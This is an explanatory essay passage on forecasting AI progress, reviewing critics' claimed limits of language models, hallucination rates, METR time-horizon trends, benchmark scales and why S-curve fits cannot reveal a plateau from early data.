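The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has published the best-known lists of failures. For *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, he gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the beginnings of sentences to continue. GPT-2 gave five as the total when one trophy was added to two others, and 24 as the total when one cookie was put on each of four plates. Marcus treated GPT-2 as an experiment in whether a system could learn to understand language from data alone, with almost no built-in knowledge. He wrote that the experiment had so far failed and that it was "time to consider investing in different approaches".

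That August Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, published 157 tests of GPT-3 in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). One prompt described a person drinking cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard, and had dropped any that a game running on GPT-3 handled sensibly.

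In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried some of the prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 (Alexander, 2022, *My Bet*). He counted between five and seven correct answers to nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and gave the model four and a half out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. Alexander thought some of the remaining errors were due to flawed prompts. Marcus wanted "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" to end in "English", but the models wrote "Spanish". People from New Jersey don't usually say that they speak fluent English, and when Alexander rewrote the sentence to be about a first language, the model completed it with "English".

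Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, then reran almost the whole list and found much less progress, with 50% successes against 45% in 2020. The newer model failed some questions that the old one had answered correctly, such as how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join. Davis and Marcus pointed out that Alexander had retested only past failures, which can reveal improvement but not deterioration. Six prompts is also a tiny sample, since a model with an even chance on each would get at least four right about a third of the time.

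*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4, released in March 2023, correctly answered all 15 prompts in Alexander's post. Some readers suspected that OpenAI had trained it on the prompts, since these had been online for years. Another reader reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well.

Marcus had already answered Alexander in *What does it mean when an AI fails*, before GPT-4 appeared. He agreed that the chance of a correct answer to any given prompt had gone up, but saw no sign that the systems had gained a model of how the world works. He offered to bet that, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis could find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day.

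Critics kept finding such failures in GPT-4. Marcus deserves credit for predicting this, but it was a safe prediction. If a model fails on 10% of prompts, someone who tries 200 in a day can expect to find 20 failures. If its successor fails on 1%, the same person can still expect to find two, even though the error rate has dropped by 90%. Lists of failures usually omit the number of attempts, which is the information a forecaster most needs.

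### The object on the table

In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dark Matter of Intelligence and Self-Supervised Learning* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that babies learn how the world works mostly by watching it, and that this background knowledge is why teenagers can learn to drive in about 20 hours. He expected models trained on text to keep lacking some of this knowledge. For example, everyone knows that pushing a table also moves the object on top of it. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it.

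This is a better argument than a list of errors because it identifies a cause and makes a prediction. The prediction failed quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, noted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 handled such questions easily about a year later. Text is full of trays, carts and lorries with things on them, so a model that predicts such text well can learn what happens to the things when the tray moves, even if LeCun was right that nobody had written the fact down. The test is imperfect because LeCun's interview also put the example into words.

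LeCun's later claims were broader. By 2024, he was arguing in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Meta AI, Open Source, Limits of LLMs* that models like GPT-4 were not the way to superhuman intelligence. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble reports LeCun's point that a small child has taken in about as much raw data through its eyes as a large language model has from text that would take a person some 400,000 years to read. LeCun concluded that training on text alone would never produce human-level AI. He also said that language models were "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions, though he saw a use for them in coding and mathematics.

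The word "completely" was too strong. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The other 39 failed, so LeCun may be right that physical skills are harder to learn this way. The claim about text alone may never be tested fairly, because the leading developers now also train their models on images.

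### Explanation and impossible languages

In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a *New York Times* essay of 8 March 2023, two linguists and an AI researcher relied much more on theory than on tests (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023). They thought machine learning could only describe and predict, not explain, which left programs like ChatGPT with "ineradicable defects". When someone lets go of an apple, for example, "the apple falls" is a description, and "the apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that the apple would not have fallen but for gravity.

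*The False Promise of ChatGPT* suggested that a program might well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John refuses to talk to people, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. The essay does not report testing this, and readers who tried the sentence on ChatGPT got the right meaning. ChatGPT could also explain why apples fall. In *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, Aaronson was surprised that even many experts who were critical of language models refused to defend the essay.

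Chomsky and colleagues also claimed that language models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones, whereas children can learn only languages with a certain kind of structure. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small models of the GPT-2 type on ordinary English and on versions of English altered by rules that no human language uses, such as shuffling the words or placing a grammatical marker a fixed number of words after the verb. The models learned the altered versions less easily. Ziv, Lan and colleagues tried more languages in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) and found that the same type of model mostly learned the possible and impossible versions about equally easily, so the question is still open.

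In a May 2023 interview with C. J. Polychroniou, Chomsky repeated the point about impossible languages. If he is right, language models are poor theories of how children learn to speak. But that doesn't imply the models will be bad at any task, because being able to learn additional languages doesn't make a system less capable.

The essay also described the programs as "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". That claim is hard to reconcile with the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026, because a proof shows that something could not have been otherwise. Defenders of the essay could reply that those systems also learned by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which makes them a different kind of program from the ChatGPT of 2023. The diagnosis might then still be right about the earlier programs, but the forecast would apply only to a design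 that developers have moved on from.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Apple researchers reported a failure that looked like a hard limit. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on four puzzles they could make harder one step at a time. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $n$ discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, or 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As they approached that size, they also began to write less working, even though they had room for more. Giving them the solution method didn't help.

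Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists Anthropic's model Claude Opus as a co-author. In one of the puzzles, River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the researchers had counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room because they had to list every move, and that they did well when asked for a short program that would print the moves. Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes.

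The token limit explains only part of the collapse. If each move takes about ten tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), a ten-disc solution needs about 10,000 tokens and a 13-disc solution about 82,000. Some of the models had a limit of 64,000, so they could not have listed the longer solution but had plenty of room for the shorter one. The Apple team had also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that was solvable in 11.

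Small errors also add up. If a model makes each move correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of completing the whole puzzle is

$$P = p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

If a model makes each move in the Tower of Hanoi correctly with probability $p = 0.999$, its chance of solving the puzzle without an error is 97% for five discs, 77% for eight, 36% for ten and under 2% for twelve. A graph of those results would look like a collapse in reasoning, even though the model is equally good at every move.

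Later experiments separated the real failures from the artefacts. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles and found that models could solve others with more than 100 pairs. But the models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work in stages. In November 2025 Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split a 20-disc puzzle into single moves, had repeated runs of a small model vote on each one, and completed more than a million moves without a mistake. The Apple team had found a real weakness in long, unaided work, but engineers could work around it without a new kind of model.

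Marcus, who had welcomed the Apple paper, thought it embarrassing that such expensive models could not reliably solve a puzzle that Herbert Simon had solved with AI in 1957. That is a fair complaint about the models of June 2025, but it doesn't show how long the problem will last.

### Guessing

The critics' complaint about reliability has held up best. In 2022 Marcus stood by the 2020 judgment that GPT-3 was "not a reliable interpreter of the world" and expected GPT-4 to be unreliable too. Four years later, some leading models still make up an answer more often than not when they don't know a fact.

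Artificial Analysis measures this by counting how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

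All four are language models, so language models don't inherently have to guess half the time. Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in November 2025. The weakness persists in some companies' products, but Google almost eliminated it in one of its models within a year.

Researchers have also proposed a cause. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argued that training and testing reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always beats admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, guessing pays only when the chance $p$ of being right satisfies

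$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. If this diagnosis is right, developers can reduce guessing by changing how they score their models.

A model can have a low guessing rate and still lack knowledge, so forecasters need to track both. A model that can correctly answer 60 out of 100 questions and guesses on 59% of the rest gives about 24 wrong answers. If its successor can correctly answer 80 and guesses at the same rate, it gives about 12. Users would see half as many errors even though the guessing rate had not changed.

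Models also remain weaker at visual computer use than at software work, and at tasks that need judgement than at tasks with checkable answers.

### Falling error rates

The best way to tell a lasting limit from a temporary one is to test each new generation of models on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, and see whether the error rate falls and how fast. If the error rate stays flat for several generations while the models improve at other things, the critic's diagnosis is probably right.

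A bet that Alexander made in June 2022 shows how this works. The image generators of the time could draw the things in a prompt but often combined them wrongly, putting lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. A commenter called Vitor thought that fixing this would take a real understanding of the world. They agreed on five prompts, with ten images for each, and Alexander would win if by June 2025 at least three of the prompts had produced one fully correct image. Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the results:

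| Date | Best system | Prompts passed, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 (Alexander's own scoring) | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

Vitor wrongly expected the weakness to last, but the optimists expected it to be overcome sooner than it was. Alexander claimed victory in September 2022, but independent graders then accepted only one prompt. Forecasters answering Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) gave a 90% chance of a win that year, which didn't happen. The scoring was also lenient. A system that gets one image in five right has an 89% chance of producing at least one correct image in ten, so luck may have contributed to the early passes. GPT-4o later got all five prompts right on the first attempt.

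To estimate how long a weakness will last, a forecaster also needs to know how low the error rate has to go. If errors halve every $H$ years, the time to get from a rate $e_0$ to an acceptable rate $e^*$ is

$$t = H \log_2 \frac{e_0}{e^*}$$

Errors on the harder, altered reading test that Bowman discussed roughly halved between 2017 and 2019, from 61% to 31%. At that pace, they would take about 12 years to fall from 61% to 1%, while a halving every six months would take about three. These estimates assume a constant pace, and two models are a poor guide to what that pace is. On Davis and Marcus's list, the share of failed or flawed answers fell only from 55% to 50% between 2020 and 2022, which implies a halving time of more than 14 years. Less than a year later, GPT-4 answered all the prompts in Alexander's post.

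Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, conceded the bet but denied that image generators had mastered the general skill, since developers can train a model on any prompts that have become well known. GPT-4o failed four times in a row to draw a stage with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and two other odd characters. Marcus found half a dozen such failures in less than an hour and predicted that they would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. If he can still find six in an hour then, that will be good evidence of a lasting limit, but if it takes him a week, the weakness will be clearly disappearing even though he will still have failures to publish.

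## Straight-line projection and the choice of scale

A forecaster who accepts that today's failures are temporary still has to estimate how fast they will disappear. Assuming that next year will bring about as much progress as last year gives too low an estimate if the quantity being forecast is compounding. Psychologists have known for fifty years that people tend to make this mistake.

### Guessing at compound growth

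Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, showed people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked them to estimate, by intuition, its value five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Someone who kept adding the latest gain of 93 would get 613. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to guess less than a tenth of the correct value. Faster growth made the errors worse. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with growing quantities.

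Wagenaar and Sagaria could describe the answers with an exponential curve whose exponent was too small, multiplied by a constant that made up part of the difference. Most people were therefore not projecting a straight line. But someone who expects growth to speed up and halves the exponent in the pollution example still gets about 1,800, which is 8% of the right answer.

Schonger and Sele (2020) found the same bias during the pandemic, in *How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases*. In their scenario, a country has 974 cases, growing by 26% a day, and public health measures would cut the growth to 9%. After 30 days the country would have about a million cases without the measures and about 13,000 with them, but most participants drastically underestimated how many cases the measures would prevent. They did better when the experimenters described the growth by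 its doubling time instead of its daily percentage. When asked how much time the measures would gain, the median participant answered correctly.

These experiments tested mental arithmetic, which a forecaster can avoid by using a spreadsheet. They also used quantities that grew exponentially, and AI progress may not. So the bias helps explain why people might underestimate AI progress, but it isn't evidence that the progress will continue.

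In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025), Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked on AlphaGo, accused commentators of judging AI by its present mistakes and ignoring its rate of improvement. He compared them to people who treated Covid as a remote problem in early 2020 while case numbers were doubling. Schrittwieser argued that commentators see AI make mistakes when it writes programs and conclude that it will never do the job properly, even though it could hardly write programs at all a few years earlier.

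Schrittwieser extended METR's trend and predicted that AI systems would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Whether that came true depends on the success rate required. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only a little over an hour at 80%. Critics could also object to the pandemic comparison, because Covid cases stopped doubling as people changed their behaviour and became immune. The comparison gives good reason to expect the next few doublings but little reason to expect the next twenty.

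### Five hours in January

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how much the choice of curve matters over a single year. In January the best system METR had measured was Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% time horizon of about five hours.

To draw a straight line from there, a forecaster needs to know how many hours the horizon gains per year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a set of revised estimates from late January, gives about 6 minutes for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5, from November 2025. That is a gain of about 3.4 hours a year. Here is what several assumptions imply for twelve months later, starting from five hours:

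| Assumption | Best 50% horizon after a year |
|---|---|
| No change | 5 hours |
| Straight line, 3.4 hours a year | about 8.5 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 16 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 34 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 40 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 86 hours |

The slope of the straight line also depends on where it starts. Starting from GPT-4 in March 2023 gives a gain of only about 2 hours a year and a forecast of 7 hours. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 gives almost 6 hours a year and a forecast of 11 hours. The line gets steeper each time someone refits it to more recent data, so a straight line is the wrong shape for this trend.

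Cotra avoided this mistake. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The pace showed signs of having picked up, so Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, equivalent to a doubling every 5.3 months. The ends of Cotra's range, 15 and 40 hours, correspond to doubling times of 7.6 and 4 months.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's estimate of 12 hours was already above the straight-line forecast for the whole year. The estimate is weak evidence on its own, because its wide confidence interval started at 5.3 hours and barely excluded no improvement at all. Cotra put more weight on the individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's collection that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four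 reliably. Other AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, projects that would have taken people weeks or months.

By March, Cotra was guessing more than 100 hours by the end of the year. Getting from 12 hours in February to 100 in December takes a doubling every 3.3 months. Cotra's January forecast therefore had the right shape but, on this view, the wrong rate. Errors in the rate compound over time. A forecaster who assumes a doubling every seven months when the truth is every four will be too low by a factor of 2.4 after one year and about 6 after two.

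METR published its revised estimates two weeks after Cotra's forecast. They put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Extending the 89-day trend would have given a forecast of 86 hours, but it is easy to pick the right window afterwards. A short window picks up a change of pace quickly but is more easily skewed by one unusual model, while a long window averages out such models but takes years to show a change.

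Forecasts that assume an acceleration can fail too. At the start of 2025 there were decent arguments that progress would be very fast, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by that August. GPT-5's actual horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt estimated that the doubling time had fallen from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025, so progress had sped up, but less than those arguments had suggested.

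### Linear in what?

The straight-line projections so far have been in hours. Straight lines on some other scales also work quite well.

Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Ho, Denain and colleagues described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The idea comes from educational testing, where two students may sit different exams and the examiners still want to compare them. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, $C$, and the benchmark's difficulty, $D$:

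$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses, and $\alpha$ measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If enough models have scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks, a computer can find the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ that best fit all the results at once.

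The best models' ECI scores have risen in roughly a straight line, while their time horizons have grown exponentially over the same years. A reader who sees only one of these measures could think AI progress is steady or explosive, depending on which one it is.

The two charts are compatible, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose that each AI system has an ability $A$, and that its odds of completing a task fall as the task gets longer:

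$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = A - \beta \log_2 t$$

As before, $p$ is the chance of success and $t$ is the time the task takes a person. The 50% horizon $h$ is the length at which the left side is zero, so

$$\log_2 h = \frac{A}{\beta}, \qquad h = 2^{A/\beta}$$

If ability ($A$) rises by the same amount every year, hours ($h$) grow by the same factor every year, which is exponential growth.

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian showed that this works on real data. They estimated the abilities of AI systems directly from their results on METR's tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of task length. They then converted the abilities to hours using only a constant and a scaling factor. The result was almost identical to METR's chart, and the abilities accounted for 99.6% of the variation in log horizons. The ECI draws on different benchmarks, so its scores may not match METR's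 this closely, but the two charts have the same kind of relationship.

Neither chart shows capability in its true unit. If hours were the true unit, the seven-hour gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything AI researchers had achieved up to Opus 4.5, which added up to only five hours. Few people believe that. Hours measure human working time, and a task that takes twice as long is not necessarily twice as hard.

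The ECI may come closer to equal steps, but its units have no meaning outside the index. Epoch AI chose the zero and the size of a point for convenience and has since changed them, so GPT-5 scored 2.7 on the original scale and about 150 on a later one. It therefore makes no sense to call one model "10% more capable" than another because its ECI is 10% higher. The order of the models is much more reliable than the distances between them, which depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, only shifted and stretched. Other curves would fit the scores about as well but space the models differently.

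Earthquakes have a similar pair of scales, magnitude and energy. Each step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so a steady rise in magnitude is an exponential rise in energy. Seismologists can use either scale because they know how to convert between them and what each amount of energy does to a building. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI, so nobody can say whether capability is growing linearly or exponentially without specifying the measure.

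Forecasters can mostly avoid the question of which scale is right. They can choose the scale on which past progress looks most even, extend the trend, and convert the result into something people care about, such as the chance that an AI system completes a week-long project. A straight line in $A$ and the matching exponential in $h$ give the same answer. The forecast goes wrong when someone assumes that one quantity will grow linearly because another did, for example by adding a fixed number of hours to $h$ each year because the ECI chart looked straight.

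A trend that is straight on a better scale can also change slope. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) discusses METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. On the ECI, this estimate means that the line has become about twice as steep, and anyone who extended the earlier slope would have forecast too little progress, as Cotra did with hours.

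### What percentages hide

Most people meet AI progress as percentages on a benchmark, and percentages are a worse scale than either of these. They squeeze differences together at both ends. A standard remedy is to use log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The log-odds are zero at 50%. They have no upper or lower limit, so a model's log-odds can keep rising as its score approaches 100%. The main reason for using this scale here is that the formulas above are straight lines on it.

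| Change in score | Points gained | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 50% to 52% | 2 | 0.08 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 0.71 |

A model whose score rises from 2% to 4% in one period has gained only two percentage points, but its log-odds have risen by 0.71. That is nearly as much as a rise from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as much as a rise from 10% to 12%. If the score keeps rising by two points per period, it will take 23 more periods to reach 50%, but if the log-odds keep rising by 0.71, it will take between four and five.

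Measuring such small scores reliably takes a large test, though. On a benchmark of 100 questions, scores of 2% and 4% differ by only two correct answers, which could easily be luck, and a log-odds scale magnifies that noise along with any real progress.

The same squeezing at the top makes a benchmark look as if AI has stopped improving. Take an imaginary benchmark on which every task takes a person two hours, and a series of AI systems whose time horizon doubles from each one to the next. In the simple case where METR's slope is 1, the chance of success is $h/(h+t)$, so the scores are:

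| 50% horizon | Score | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 11% | |
| 30 minutes | 20% | 9 |
| 1 hour | 33% | 13 |
| 2 hours | 50% | 17 |
| 4 hours | 67% | 17 |
| 8 hours | 80% | 13 |
| 16 hours | 89% | 9 |
| 32 hours | 94% | 5 |
| 64 hours | 97% | 3 |

Each system improves on the last by the same factor, a gain of 0.69 in log-odds, but the chart of scores steepens, slows down and levels off. The last three systems gain nine, five and three points, and a journalist comparing them might well write that progress was running out. An S-curve fitted to these scores would have a ceiling, but only because the test has a maximum score.

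Progress is also hard to see at the bottom of the scale. If the horizon doubles three times, from one minute to eight, the score on this benchmark rises only from about 1% to 6%. An observer could conclude that the systems were not improving shortly before the scores began to rise quickly.

Error rates are a better guide near the top of the scale. Between the last two systems, errors fall from 6% to 3%, which matters a lot to anyone who has to check the work. But even error rates stop being useful if the benchmark contains mistakes. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, a model that solves everything correctly scores 95%, and no later model can beat that by answering correctly. To find out whether progress has stopped, researchers have to give the same models a harder test. If those scores are also flat, the plateau may be real.

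METR's chart ended in May 2026 with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview because METR had run out of tasks that were hard enough. Anyone who looked at it that autumn would have seen no higher points.

### Whether the horizon can be trusted

So much now rests on METR's time horizons that their errors matter. METR's staff have published many of the criticisms themselves.

In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, who led the original study, wrote that people overstate how precise the measurements are. METR had given Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5, so it makes little sense to care whether one model is 10% ahead of another.

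In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry analysed the same results in different ways. When he counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as solved by Opus 4.6, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved its results. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and METR's formula can only account for those failures by making the curve of success rate against task length shallower. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so failures on short tasks raise the estimated horizon.

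METR had also mistakenly used a fitting method that penalised steep curves. Correcting it in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry suspected that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

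The human task times are also uncertain. Of the 31 tasks in METR's collection that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. Barry found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the longest tasks, because the highest figures in any noisy list tend to be too high. Barry's rough correction would cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though anything from no cut to 60% was possible.

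The growth rate survives most of this. If every horizon is too high by the same factor $c$, then

$$\log_2(c\,h) = \log_2 c + \log_2 h$$

and the whole line on the logarithmic chart moves up without getting steeper. An error changes the doubling time only if it affects some models more than others. Suppose that METR had overestimated the horizon of Opus 4.5 by a factor of two and got GPT-4's right. Between the two models, over 32 months, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 320, or 6.5 doublings at about one every five months. Taking away one doubling lengthens that to nearly six months, which isn't a big change.

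The same error matters much more over a short period. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320 in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months. With one fewer doubling, the doubling time would be 6.4 months, close to the old long-run rate. The evidence that growth sped up in 2025 is therefore a good deal weaker than the evidence that horizons grow exponentially, which is strong. Kwa relays this worry from a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, who pointed out that a consistent error in the lengths of long tasks could mislead METR about the acceleration. ErnestScribbler raised the related possibility that the doubling time itself could be wrong if the harder tasks went to stronger people, which only METR has the data to check.

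The choice of tasks also affects the rate. When METR changed its collection of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The models had not changed, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 because estimates for older models were now lower and those for newer models higher.

In an October 2026 reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian examined whether equal steps on METR's chart mean equal steps in difficulty. They used METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 AI systems. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, but they allowed the relationship to curve, using the same curve for all the systems. When they held out a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the results, their method beat a METR-style baseline on all 12 of their accuracy measures.

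The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A slight improvement can therefore move a system across most of this range, making its horizon seem to have multiplied. Estimates changed most for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of the new figures fell outside METR's confidence intervals. The methods gave nearly the same estimates for the strongest systems.

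Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. METR's method estimates horizons without using release dates, so the formula doesn't create the growth. But they warn that the collection has no tasks longer than about 30 hours, and that difficulty may flatten again beyond that or rise steeply. The current data can't show whether a jump from one week to one month would be easy or take years.

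Cotra suggests that systems that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to keep going on projects of almost any size, with some agents planning and others carrying out the pieces. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split up because each step depends on the one before, but a project that takes a person several months usually consists of smaller jobs that a team could divide. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. To the extent that it does, a system with a "one-year horizon" could do little that a system with a one-month horizon couldn't.

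This evidence covers only software tasks that a computer can grade. Kwa notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) argues that horizons for everyday research work at OpenAI and Google are far shorter than those extrapolated from METR's chart. METR's tasks are also the kind that companies can most easily train on, because any task with an automatic grader can be used for training.

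METR tried to address some of these problems in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

METR also included work that takes judgement, and the results there were much less impressive. Its staff thought none of the new AI evaluations the models designed would be useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models were improving, though. METR described newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". Those grades rank the models but don't measure the distance between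 them, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

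## Fitting an S-curve to find a plateau

The exponential growth of AI time horizons has to end at some point, because nothing can keep doubling forever. An S-curve is easy to fit to the measurements so far and gives a ceiling and an exact date, but the measurements contain almost no information about the ceiling until growth has already slowed a great deal.

### Why early data hide the ceiling

Long before its inflection point $t_0$, a logistic S-curve with ceiling $K$ and growth rate $r$ is nearly an exponential:

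$$\frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}} \approx K e^{r(t-t_0)} = \big(K e^{-r t_0}\big)\, e^{rt}$$

Early data can reveal $r$ and the product in brackets, but not $K$ and $t_0$ separately. If the ceiling were twice as high and the inflection point came one doubling time later, the early part of the curve would look the same.

Here are three curves that start at 1 and at first double every period:

| Periods | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
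|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 100 | 1 | 7.5 | 24 | 56 | 91 |
| Ceiling of 1,000 | 1 | 7.9 | 31 | 114 | 506 |
| No ceiling | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 1,024 |

After three periods the lowest curve is only 6% below the highest. After seven it is less than half as high, but by then it has passed its inflection point, at 6.6 periods.

There is a simple rule for how visible a ceiling is. If $E$ is the exponential that the S-curve $y$ followed at the start, then

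$$\frac{y}{E} = 1 - \frac{y}{K}$$

On a logistic S-curve, a quantity at 5% of its ceiling is 5% below the exponential that matches its early growth, and a quantity at half its ceiling is 50% below. METR's estimates for recent models could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so a slowdown would be hard to see in them before the inflection point.

Small errors also have large effects on the fit. Suppose that the first two measurements are 1 and 2, and that the third is close to 4. Exactly one S-curve passes through all three points, and its ceiling is $4/(4-y)$, where $y$ is the third measurement:

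| Third measurement | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 3.8 | 20 |
| 3.9 | 40 |
| 3.96 | 100 |
| 3.996 | 1,000 |
| 4 | none |

A 5% error in one measurement can change the fitted curve from unlimited growth to a plateau at 20. METR cites this sensitivity as a reason not to fit an S-curve to its time horizons, since small differences in early data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes".

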